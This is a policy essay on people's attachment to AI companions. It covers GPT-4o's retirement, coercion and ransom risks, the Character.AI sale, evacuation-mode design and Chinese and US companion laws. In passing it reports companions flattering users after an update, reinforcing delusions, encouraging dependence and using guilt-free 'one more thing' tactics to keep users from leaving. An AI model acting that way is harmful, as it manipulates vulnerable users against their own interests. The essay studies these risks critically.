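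Openness about the danger would not have satisfied everyone. In about 21% of the posts that contained a demand, users opposed changes to the model's behaviour while it was still available, including safety mechanisms and the automatic switching of sensitive conversations to other models. These measures were milder than retirement. Some may have been clumsy, but a company has fewer options if it cannot make a popular model safer without a user revolt.

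### Why GPT-4o was not an emergency recall

OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o in stages, and some business customers kept it until April. A company that had found an immediate danger would presumably have cut everyone off at once. If the Journal's sources are right, safety was part of the reason for the withdrawal, but OpenAI handled it as an ordinary product decision.

The campaign also failed in the end. More than 20,000 people signed over half a dozen petitions, but the company retired GPT-4o on the announced date. Affection can't explain all of the six-month delay, because the defenders were also paying customers and the company had credited the model with large increases in daily use. No one has measured how much harm the model did in those six months that a newer one would have avoided.

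The case shows that attached users can help delay the withdrawal of a model with known safety problems. It does not show what they would do if a company announced that a model was, for example, helping people make weapons and had to be withdrawn that afternoon. Many might accept it, since the danger would be easier to believe and would threaten them too. They would also have no time to organise. Users of a model they could download and run themselves would not need to organise, because the company could not take back their copies.

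### Threats against pets in abusive homes

Coercion through a companion requires someone who controls what a person loves and lets them keep it only if they comply, as violent partners do with animals. Nobody at OpenAI was using GPT-4o to force its users to do anything.

In 1998, the psychologist Frank Ascione published a survey of 38 women at a shelter for abused women in Utah. Of the 28 who had recently owned a pet, 71% said their partner had threatened, hurt or killed one. Concern for an animal had kept 18%, only a handful of women, from coming to the shelter sooner. In a larger study in 2007, Ascione and his colleagues compared 101 women in shelters with 120 who reported no violence from a partner. Of the women in shelters, 54% said their partner had hurt or killed a pet, compared with 5% of the others.

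Faunalytics' *Why Crisis Management Must Include Companion Animals*, a summary of a review of 42 studies, reports higher figures. It says 81% of survivors reported threats against their animals and 55% said a partner or former partner had harmed or killed the animals. It gives no sample sizes for these percentages, so they deserve less weight than Ascione's comparison.

Studies in shelters miss women who are still at home because of a pet, so they may underestimate how often an animal keeps someone with a violent partner. They may also overestimate how common cruelty to animals is in abusive relationships generally, because women in shelters have often suffered severe violence.

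In a flood, the risk of being separated from a pet depends on things like shelter rules, but an abuser raises that risk on purpose and can make a threat more believable by hurting the animal once. Leaving without the pet does not end the threat, because the abuser still has the animal and can use it to demand that the person come back.

The nearest equivalent for an AI companion would be a partner who knows the password or pays the subscription and threatens to delete the companion. This scenario is hypothetical, and the pet studies can't show how often such a threat would work. A person can flee with a companion on their phone, and only an abuser who controls the account could carry out the threat, but they could do so from anywhere.

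### Price rises

A company can charge for continued access to a companion without threatening anyone. After August 2025, only people who paid at least $20 a month could use GPT-4o in ChatGPT, so someone whose companion depended on it had to spend at least $240 a year or lose the companion. This shows that attachment can cost users money, but it isn't evidence of extortion, because OpenAI still offered other models for free and keeping an old one running costs money.

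Raising the price because users are attached would be different. Suppose 100,000 people each pay $20 a month for a companion, or $2 million a month in total. If the company doubled the price, it could lose up to half of them before its income fell. Half of ordinary customers might well leave, but people who think they would be abandoning a partner are less likely to. Wu cites a 2016 argument by the economist Barbara Engels that people who cannot take their data elsewhere have less power to negotiate when a service changes its prices. This problem is worse with AI companions, because even a user who can export every chat may not believe the same companion will exist on another service.

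### Hijacked accounts and ransom

Criminals could use the same attachment more directly. A thief who got into an account could change the password and demand money to return the companion. In a simple model, a user would pay up to sV, where V is the companion's dollar value to them and s is how much they think refusing raises the chance of losing it. Someone who valued a companion at $2,000 and put s at 0.4 would pay up to $800.

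A company that keeps recent backups and can return stolen accounts quickly could bring s close to zero. The thief might then gain more by threatening to publish the conversations. That would be ordinary blackmail, and it would work even on people who don't care about the chatbot but have told it their secrets.

Knox and colleagues raise the hypothetical risk that, because AI companions are software, someone could copy one, subject the copy to simulated torture and demand money to stop. The example they cite comes from fiction by Ted Chiang. The user's own companion would be unharmed, so the threat would work only on someone who believed the copy could suffer. Users could plausibly believe this, since some of those Chen and colleagues interviewed in China spoke of their AI as conscious.

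### The Character.AI bankruptcy

Loss of control already happens when a company runs out of money. Character.AI, once worth over $1 billion, announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 (Futurism, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*, October 2026). It had faced lawsuits over the deaths of underage users.

When Character.AI went bankrupt, the assets available to pay its debts included years of intimate conversations. TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (November 2026) describes the states' objection. In early December, a buyer won the platform at auction for over $32 million, subject to court approval. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, the company said the service would keep running and users' data would move with it, except for the accounts and data of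 people under 18.

For adult users, this is probably better than a closure like Soulmate's, because their companions should still be there. But users do not choose the new owner, and someone who objects to the buyer may have to give up their companion to leave. Excluding minors protects their privacy, but any characters and conversations they saved will not move to the new owner.

None of this is coercion, and there is no evidence that the buyer plans any. Knox and colleagues put the platform's active users in the millions. If two million remain, the buyer paid about $16 for each, less than one month's $20 subscription. After the sale, an owner who needed to earn that money back could charge for old conversations, add advertising or make the characters more demanding, and the most attached users would find it hardest to refuse.

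Chiang also imagined this kind of pressure, in a story that Knox and colleagues quote. A group of digital beings live in a virtual world that shuts down, and their owners cannot afford to move them to another. A company offers to pay for the move if it can adapt copies of them as sexual partners, and one owner signs. The company makes no threat, because the shutdown has already put the owners under pressure.

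### When everyone loses a companion at once

When ByteDance removed companions from Doubao, it set one date for millions of characters. Engineers call this correlated failure, in which many things fail together because they share a cause. Pets do not all depend on one owner, and even during Hurricane Katrina, owners lost their animals through many separate decisions by households, shelters and rescue crews in one region.

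Correlation can leave the average risk unchanged and still make the worst case far worse. Suppose a million people each have a separate 1% chance of losing a companion in any year. About 10,000 will lose one every year, and the number will nearly always fall between 9,800 and 10,200. Now suppose that all million use one company, which has a 1% chance of closing each year. The average is still 10,000 a year, but in most years nobody loses a companion, and about once a century all million people lose one on the same day.

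If one in 1,000 of them needed urgent help, crisis services would see about 10 extra people a year from separate losses, but 1,000 within days of the closure. Friends who used the same app would understand, but they would be grieving too and might have less support to give. People who lose the same thing on the same day can also organise, as they did in the GPT-4o campaign, which scattered pet owners rarely do.

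Central control of a large companion service would also let a criminal, a government or an owner use one threat to coerce every user, whereas a violent partner who threatens a dog can coerce only one household. No documented case here goes that far. The closest is China's ban, but its stated purpose was to protect users, not to extract anything from them.

The same control makes repairs possible. In April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update over two days that made GPT-4o start flattering its users, many of whom had no idea why. Once the company decided to reverse the update, the full rollback took about 24 hours.

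## Design and policy measures

Pet policy makes animals easier to take along in an evacuation, but it can't change the animals themselves. The makers of AI companions can make a companion easier to keep through an emergency, and they can also change how it behaves and how much attachment it encourages.

The table pairs each pet measure with its nearest AI counterpart. The letters come from the choice model, in which a person leaves if pL > C + sB.

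| What the measure changes | Pet measure | AI counterpart | Evidence for the AI measure | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fear of losing the companion (s) | Pet-friendly shelters, carriers, identity numbers | Exports, backups, notice, migration tools | Loneliness rose less after removals that came with practical support; untested in evacuations | May deepen attachment or carry harmful behaviour to a new service |
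| Pressure to stay | None | Plain farewells, an emergency mode | People leave sooner after a plain goodbye; the emergency mode is untested | Less time in the app; false alarms |
| Strength of the bond (B) | None | Tests for emotional reliance, break reminders, links to people | Better scores on a company's own tests; no measured effect on safety decisions | Some users lose comfort they value |
| Difficulty of leaving (C) | Transport and shelter for people with animals | Power and a connection in shelters | Untested | Small, since most evacuees need both anyway |
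| Attempts to get the companion back | Rescue teams for animals left behind | Staged recalls with support for users | Mixed results from past removals | A slow recall leaves a harmful model running |

### Exports, backups and notice

An export is most useful when it is complete enough to restore the companion somewhere else. Article 16 of China's Interim Measures on human-like AI services, in City-Yuwa's Japanese translation (2026), requires providers to let users copy and delete their chat records and other interaction data, but it does not require a format that another service can read. Kirk and colleagues showed that part of a companion's manner comes from the model, so even perfect records would restore only some of it.

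A better export would put the persona's description, stored memories and settings in one file, and the maker would check that a second device could restore the companion from it. For a robot or a home computer, backups could be encrypted and automatic, so the owner would not have to remember to make one before fire season.

The main value of notice may be that it gives people time to use these tools, since Do and colleagues found that it made no detectable difference to users' immediate reactions. Article 20 of the Measures requires a provider to tell users before it ends a service, or to publish an announcement promptly if it can't, but sets no minimum notice period. According to Just Security's *China’s First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line*, China's two largest AI platforms closed their custom personas in July on ten days' notice. That is enough time to download a file but short for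 someone who must choose a new service, move a companion and find out whether it still seems like the same one, although Doubao's users had three months for the move.

A company that runs out of money may be unable to keep any of these promises. To prepare for this, a company could set money aside at launch to keep an export page running for 90 days after a closure, or leave a working copy of its server software with a third party. Embodied released such software for its Moxie robots only when it was already closing. Such advance arrangements are still only proposals for AI companions.

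In November 2025 Anthropic made the broadest promise about the models themselves, committing to keep the weights of every model it has publicly released for at least as long as the company exists. Weights are the numbers that make up a model, so keeping them would let Anthropic run an old model again. The company also promised to interview each model before retiring it and to record any preferences it expressed. In a pilot interview, Claude Sonnet 3.6 gave broadly neutral answers about its own retirement but asked for more support for users who valued particular models. Anthropic then published a guidance page for people changing from one model to another.

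A person whose companion ran on a retired Claude model can't talk to it while the weights are in storage. The promise to preserve the weights may still comfort someone who thinks of retirement as a death. It could also keep them campaigning, because users in Poonsiriwong and colleagues' study who thought a change was reversible tended to go on trying to repair their companion.

### Whether continuity makes matters worse

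People may grow more attached to a companion that they expect to keep for life, in which case continuity would raise B as well as lower s. In an evacuation, the fall in s would almost certainly matter more. For example, with pL at 10 and C at 3, as before, an owner with a B of 50 and an s of 0.8 stays. If a backup cuts s to 0.05, the owner would stay only if B rose above 140.

The guarantee is dangerous if it fails. Suppose years of promised continuity have raised B to 75, and the owner then learns that the backups are gone. With s back at 0.8, sB is 60, compared with 40 without the promise. A company that can't afford to keep a promise of continuity would do better not to make it.

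Portability is also a problem when the companion itself is harmful. A company that withdraws a model for encouraging delusions achieves little if users can transfer the same behaviour to a rival's service.

One possible answer is to give the new model the user's history, their shared jokes and the persona's way of speaking, but keep the new model's own safeguards so that the harmful behaviour doesn't carry over. Keeman and Keeman's results give this some support, since the newer OpenAI models they tested scored about as high as GPT-4o for empathy and higher for detecting crises.

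But memories can carry the harm over to the new model. If a stored note reads "We agreed that the neighbours are spying on her", the new model starts out treating the user's delusion as fact. Somebody has to find and remove such notes, and the user may think they are the most important ones.

Warmth may also be hard to separate from bad judgement. *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report from the Virginia legislature's Joint Commission on Technology and Science (JCOTS), cites Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher's *Nature* paper, *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. If that holds for companions, a safer replacement may also seem colder, which is what many of GPT-4o's defenders complained about.

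An experiment could test the idea by taking companions that had come to agree with a planted false belief and moving each one to a safer model. Each would carry over either a list of facts, the facts and a description of its persona, or the full chat logs. Researchers would measure how often the new version repeated the false belief and whether users recognised their companion. If only the full logs brought the belief back, companies would know to filter those logs. If users accepted only the versions that repeated the belief, saving memories would do little to make an unsafe model easier to retire.

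### Plain farewells

A plain goodbye costs almost nothing to build, and the wellness app Flourish already gives one. It does mean that users spend less time in the app, which is presumably why several of Flourish's competitors don't do the same.

China has the widest rule. Under Article 19, when a user asks to leave by button, voice or keyword, the provider must stop the service promptly and may not obstruct the exit by continuing the conversation. The rule applies to adults as well as children.

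Oregon and Washington have narrower rules that take effect on 1 January 2027. Oregon's *Senate Bill 1546* requires operators to take reasonable measures to prevent unsolicited messages of simulated distress, loneliness or abandonment when someone wants to end a chat, use the chatbot less or delete an account. Mayer Brown's *Oregon and Washington Join California in Enacting Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) explains that this clause applies only if the operator knows or has reason to believe that the user is a minor. Washington's similar rule for minors also covers requests for gifts or purchases framed as necessary to the relationship, and statements that discourage breaks.

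The most effective technique in De Freitas and colleagues' experiment was the promise of one more thing to say. Because it expresses no distress, the clauses on distress and guilt may not cover it. Oregon's clause probably would not, but China's should, because it prohibits prolonging the conversation by any means. The "friction-free exit" that JCOTS recommends for users of every age would also cover it if legislators defined friction broadly enough.

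### An emergency mode

A companion could also help its user get out. No company is known to offer the emergency mode outlined here, and nobody has tested it:

1. With the user's permission, the app checks an official alert feed for their location.
2. If there is an order to leave, the companion repeats it, names the authority that issued it, gives the time and tells the user to go.
3. It says that the user can still reach it by phone, and asks whether they need help to get out.
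4. It stops talking, except to give short answers about leaving.

Ordinary software should check for warnings, since the model in Fadurudeen's pilot did not reliably detect that alerts were missing. If the feed fails, the app should display a fixed message that it can't check for warnings and that the user should look for them elsewhere. A fixed rule for when the mode begins would also limit false alarms.

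In an invented example, Joan writes to her AI companion, Theo, at 2:10 a.m. that she can smell smoke but would rather wait until it gets light. Theo replies, "The sheriff ordered your zone to evacuate at 2:04. Go now. Take your phone, your charger and your insulin." Joan answers that she can't face a shelter on her own. "You can reach me wherever you have a signal," Theo writes. "Do you have a way to get out?" She says she has a car. "Then go. I'll stop writing so you can leave. If you get stuck, call 911." The screen then shows only the evacuation order and an emergency button until Joan asks for help or leaves the zone.

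Theo explains the silence before it begins because Joan might otherwise take it for an outage and wait for him to come back. He promises only that she can reach him where there is a signal, since a broken promise would make her less likely to believe him next time. He keeps answering if she is trapped, because silence would then be cruel and possibly dangerous.

A drill would be a cheap first test. Volunteers who already use an AI companion would agree to a practice evacuation on an unspecified evening in a given week. Researchers would randomly assign each person to receive a phone alert alone, the alert plus their usual companion, or the alert plus the companion in emergency mode, and time how long they took to leave the house. A drill can't reproduce the fear of a real fire, but it could show whether emergency mode slows people down. If it does, that would be reason enough to drop the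 mode.

### Limiting reliance before an emergency

OpenAI has published more than most companies about emotional reliance. Its October 2025 post on sensitive conversations reports that, in an automated test, an updated GPT-5 met the company's standard in 97% of difficult conversations about reliance, compared with 50% for the earlier GPT-5. OpenAI estimated that the update cut substandard replies of this kind by about 80% in actual use. These figures describe the model's replies and don't show whether anyone became less reliant. OpenAI also added emotional reliance to the standard safety tests for its future models.

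Researchers at Hugging Face released a benchmark called INTIMA in 2025. It sends a model 368 messages like those companion users write and classifies each reply as encouraging the relationship, setting a boundary or doing neither. All four models in the original study encouraged the relationship much more often than they set boundaries. Those models are now old, and a test of single messages can't show what happens after two years of conversation. A benchmark for evacuation would need long conversation histories that end with an official order, and it would score whether the model told the user to leave.

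OpenAI's practice of switching sensitive conversations to a different model may catch more crises, but an attached user can feel that their companion has been taken away mid-conversation. An emergency mode would work better if it kept the persona's name and manner and changed only what the persona may say about the danger.

Break reminders are the most common legal remedy. Article 18 of China's rules requires one for every two hours of continuous use, for all users, and a separate warning for people who seem dependent. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) instead presents the two-hour reminder as a duty towards users who show signs of dependence. California and Oregon require a break reminder every three hours for minors. New York and Washington require a notice every three hours that the companion isn't human, and Washington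 requires it hourly for minors.

These rules would barely affect some heavy users. Li, who sometimes talked to her companion for more than five hours a day, would have seen two reminders if she talked without stopping. Chen, who exchanged roughly 140 messages a day with hers, might have seen none if she spread them out from morning to night. Future of Privacy Forum's *The Rest of the West* finds a related gap in California's law, which refers to "continuing" interactions but leaves unclear whether a pause of a few minutes restarts the count toward the next reminder.

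Reminders may not weaken a user's bond with an AI. In the experiment where people gave up money to avoid harming an AI, most of them already said it couldn't suffer. JCOTS found little evidence that particular design features generally cause emotional harm, but it still recommends measures to address the features researchers suspect, including a break reminder every two hours for all users.

Links to other people may be more useful in a disaster. Just Security reports that OpenAI may notify linked parents or guardians in cases of acute distress, and China's Measures require providers to ask users for details such as a guardian or emergency contact. With the user's consent, an app could also message that contact when an evacuation order covers the user's home. The user would need a private way to change the contact, because a violent partner might have insisted on being listed.

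### What the laws cover

Five Chinese agencies issued the Interim Measures on 10 April 2026, and the measures took effect on 15 July. They apply to services that imitate a person's character, thinking and way of communicating to provide continuing emotional interaction. They don't cover customer service, work assistants or study tools unless these also provide such interaction.

Article 8 forbids providers from catering to users so much that it causes dependence or addiction and damages real relationships. It also forbids psychological manipulation that leads users into unreasonable decisions against their interests. A companion that talked someone out of evacuating could well break the rule against manipulation. Article 10 forbids providers from making dependence, or the replacement of human contact, a goal of the service.

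Article 13 requires a provider to intervene and promptly contact a user's guardian or emergency contact if it discovers that the user's life or health is threatened or that the user faces a major loss of property. The property clause may be intended for fraud, but a user who writes that the fire has reached the end of the street faces both dangers, so on a plain reading the provider would have to act. The Measures do not mention natural disasters, evacuation or official warnings.

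| Law | In force | Pressure at goodbye | Crises covered | Closure of the service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China, Interim Measures | 15 July 2026 | Banned for all users | Threats to life or health; major property loss | Notice to users |
| New York, Article 47 | November 2025 | No rule | Suicide and self-harm | No rule |
| California, SB 243 | 1 January 2026 | No rule | Suicide and self-harm | No rule |
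| Oregon, SB 1546 | 1 January 2027 | Restricted for known or suspected minors | Suicide and self-harm | Mayer Brown lists none |
| Washington, HB 2225 | 1 January 2027 | Restricted for minors | Suicide, self-harm and eating disorders | Mayer Brown lists none |

China's rules also have weaknesses. Latham & Watkins put the maximum fine at 200,000 yuan, about $30,000, even where a violation has harmed someone's life or health. For an app with hundreds of millions of users, the regulators' power to suspend the service matters far more than the fine. Just Security notes that the required safety assessment does not score emotional dependence separately. Dong and Wang (2026), two Chinese legal scholars, criticise the definitions and the Measures' crude way of identifying vulnerable people, and suggest taking mental condition into account. The special protections depend mainly on age, so a severely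 isolated 40-year-old counts as an ordinary user.

The two earliest American laws on AI companions are mostly about suicide. *New York Senate Bill S3008C* (2025) requires every AI companion to have a protocol that detects suicidal language and refers the user to a crisis service, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day. California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) has a similar requirement and lets people injured by a violation sue for at least $1,000 per violation. Neither law mentions disasters or the closure of a service.

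Many states followed, and JCOTS counted around 100 chatbot bills in 34 states in 2026. Governors had signed 16 of them by the end of July. The usual provisions are notices that the chatbot isn't human, crisis referrals and extra protection for minors. In September, California added limits on chatbot sessions (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*) and another law that requires developers to assess risks to children and submit to an independent audit.

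New York went further on 28 October, when its governor signed a ban on a dozen "unsafe" companion features for under-18s, including flattery and any suggestion that the chatbot has emotions or a real relationship with the child. The ban takes effect on 1 January 2027. Levy (2026), in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, quotes a policy analyst who thinks vague wording could make it hard to enforce.

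The New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026), a version of the bill from before it was signed, bars a companion from using information about a minor's health or personal life that it learned more than 12 hours earlier or in a previous session. This would weaken a teenager's attachment to the companion, but it would also stop the companion from reminding a 16-year-old with asthma to take an inhaler when the family flees a wildfire, unless the subject had come up that day. The text has no exception for emergencies, but one more sentence could add it.

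In the same version, the restrictions also apply to adults until the operator has checked that they are not minors. If the signed law kept that wording, known minors in New York and adults who hadn't passed an age check would lose their companions' memory of personal matters on New Year's Day. They would have about two months' notice, and the bill has no provision for supporting them.

Legislators could cover evacuation with a short clause extending the crisis protocols they already require. The clause could, for example, require operators to pass on an evacuation order to any user they know is in the affected area, and prohibit them from discouraging that user from leaving. Operators would need a reliable alert feed and the user's location, which some users would reasonably refuse to share.

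### Restricting the bond or accommodating it

Pet policy accommodates the owner's bond with the animal, whereas China mainly restricts the user's bond with an AI companion. Article 6 of the Measures does, however, encourage companionship services for older people. Xin Yanyan (2026), a researcher at Fudan University, compares the draft Measures with the New York and California laws. According to Xin, the American approach leaves the relationship up to the user and intervenes only in extreme cases such as suicide, while the Chinese approach treats the user as vulnerable and regulates the relationship itself.

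There is a good case for restricting how strongly AI companions encourage attachment. Unlike pets, they can all be made needier overnight by a company's update, and the company earns money when people stay. A weaker bond would leave users less exposed to price rises and threats, and less reluctant to leave a burning house. It would also help other people, because a harmful model is easier to withdraw when fewer devoted users defend it.

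The first argument for accommodation is that restrictions take companions away from people who are already attached to them, which causes grief. Just Security reports that smaller Chinese apps kept running after the largest platforms closed their personas, so users could move to services with less scrutiny. Even Maoxiang, the companion app to which ByteDance directed Doubao's users, had a privacy policy in July that let the company choose whether to check users' ages. Many users also get comfort from a companion without any sign of harm, as most people do from a pet.

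JCOTS offers a compromise in which chatbots would avoid romance, flattery and imitation of human feelings by default, but users could turn these features on through an account. This respects adults' choices and might survive a legal challenge in the United States better than a ban would, because the courts have not settled whether users have a constitutional right to hear what a chatbot says. However, the people most at risk would probably be the first to turn everything on.

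Phasing in restrictions could reconcile much of the disagreement. Restriction does the least damage before a bond has formed, so rules against characters claiming to need users or manufacturing romance could apply to new characters at once. Existing users could have a longer transition, with exports and support, if the harm is slow enough to allow it. During an emergency, responders can only accommodate the bonds that people already have.

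### Shelters and isolated residents

Emergency planners can provide power and a network connection in shelters without knowing who has an AI companion, and both would help anyone who needs to call relatives or read warnings. A phone battery holds up to about 20 watt-hours, so 500 evacuees who each recharged once a day would need about 10 kilowatt-hours, which a two-kilowatt generator supplies in five hours. A desktop computer uses much more, but a shelter could store one safely without running it. Medical equipment should have first claim on the power.

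People also need to know before they leave home that the shelter has a connection. In the earlier example, a user waited at the warning stage because they expected no signal at the shelter (s = 0.3, B = 5, C = 3, pL = 4). If an announcement about working Wi-Fi cut s to 0.1, the right side would fall from 4.5 to 3.5, below pL, and the user would leave at the warning. Some pet owners stayed home during Hurricane Irene because they lacked this kind of information.

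A broad question is probably best for isolated residents. Home-care workers and volunteers who already check on people before a storm could ask, "Is there anyone or anything you would find it hard to leave behind?" and then, "Can it come with you?" Residents could then mention a cat, a husband's ashes or an AI companion on an old computer without having to admit to a relationship they expect a stranger to laugh at. No one has tested these questions.

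Surveys after disasters should also ask about AI companions, but ordinary samples would include very few people who stayed home because of one. Companies could help researchers find more of them by inviting users in an evacuated area to answer a researcher's questions. If 2,000 respondents had a strong bond with their companion, and it kept one in 50 of them at home, as assumed earlier, the survey would find about 40 cases. A result near zero would therefore suggest that the assumed rate is too high.

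### Staged recalls

Article 24 of China's Measures requires a provider that discovers a major safety risk to restrict functions, suspend the service or take similar action. It doesn't mention help for users. A company could plan for both by deciding in advance how quickly different dangers call for a withdrawal:

- For an immediate danger, it would switch the model off for everyone, explain why within the hour, and keep chat records and crisis support available.
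- For a serious but slower danger, it would close the model to new users, disable the riskiest functions and finish the withdrawal within days or weeks.
- For an ordinary retirement, it would give several months' notice, offer migration tools and allow a proper goodbye.

If the company published these rules before launch and then kept to them, a protest would seem less likely to succeed. An honest explanation would also raise q, the user's belief that the danger is real. OpenAI's retirement notice for GPT-4o lacked such an explanation. An outside body that could inspect the evidence and confirm the danger might persuade users who no longer trust the company.

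Withdrawing a model gradually puts less strain on support services but can allow more harm. In the earlier example, a million users lost their companions at once, and crisis services faced 1,000 people within days. If the company instead removed the model for a tenth of users at the start of each week for ten weeks, those services would face about 100 people a week. But if the model causes 20 serious harms a week at full use, the staged withdrawal would allow about 90 harms that an immediate one would have prevented. That is far too many if the only benefit is a shorter queue. For a model that dangerous, the company should first arrange the extra crisis staff, within hours if it can, and then switch the model off for everyone.
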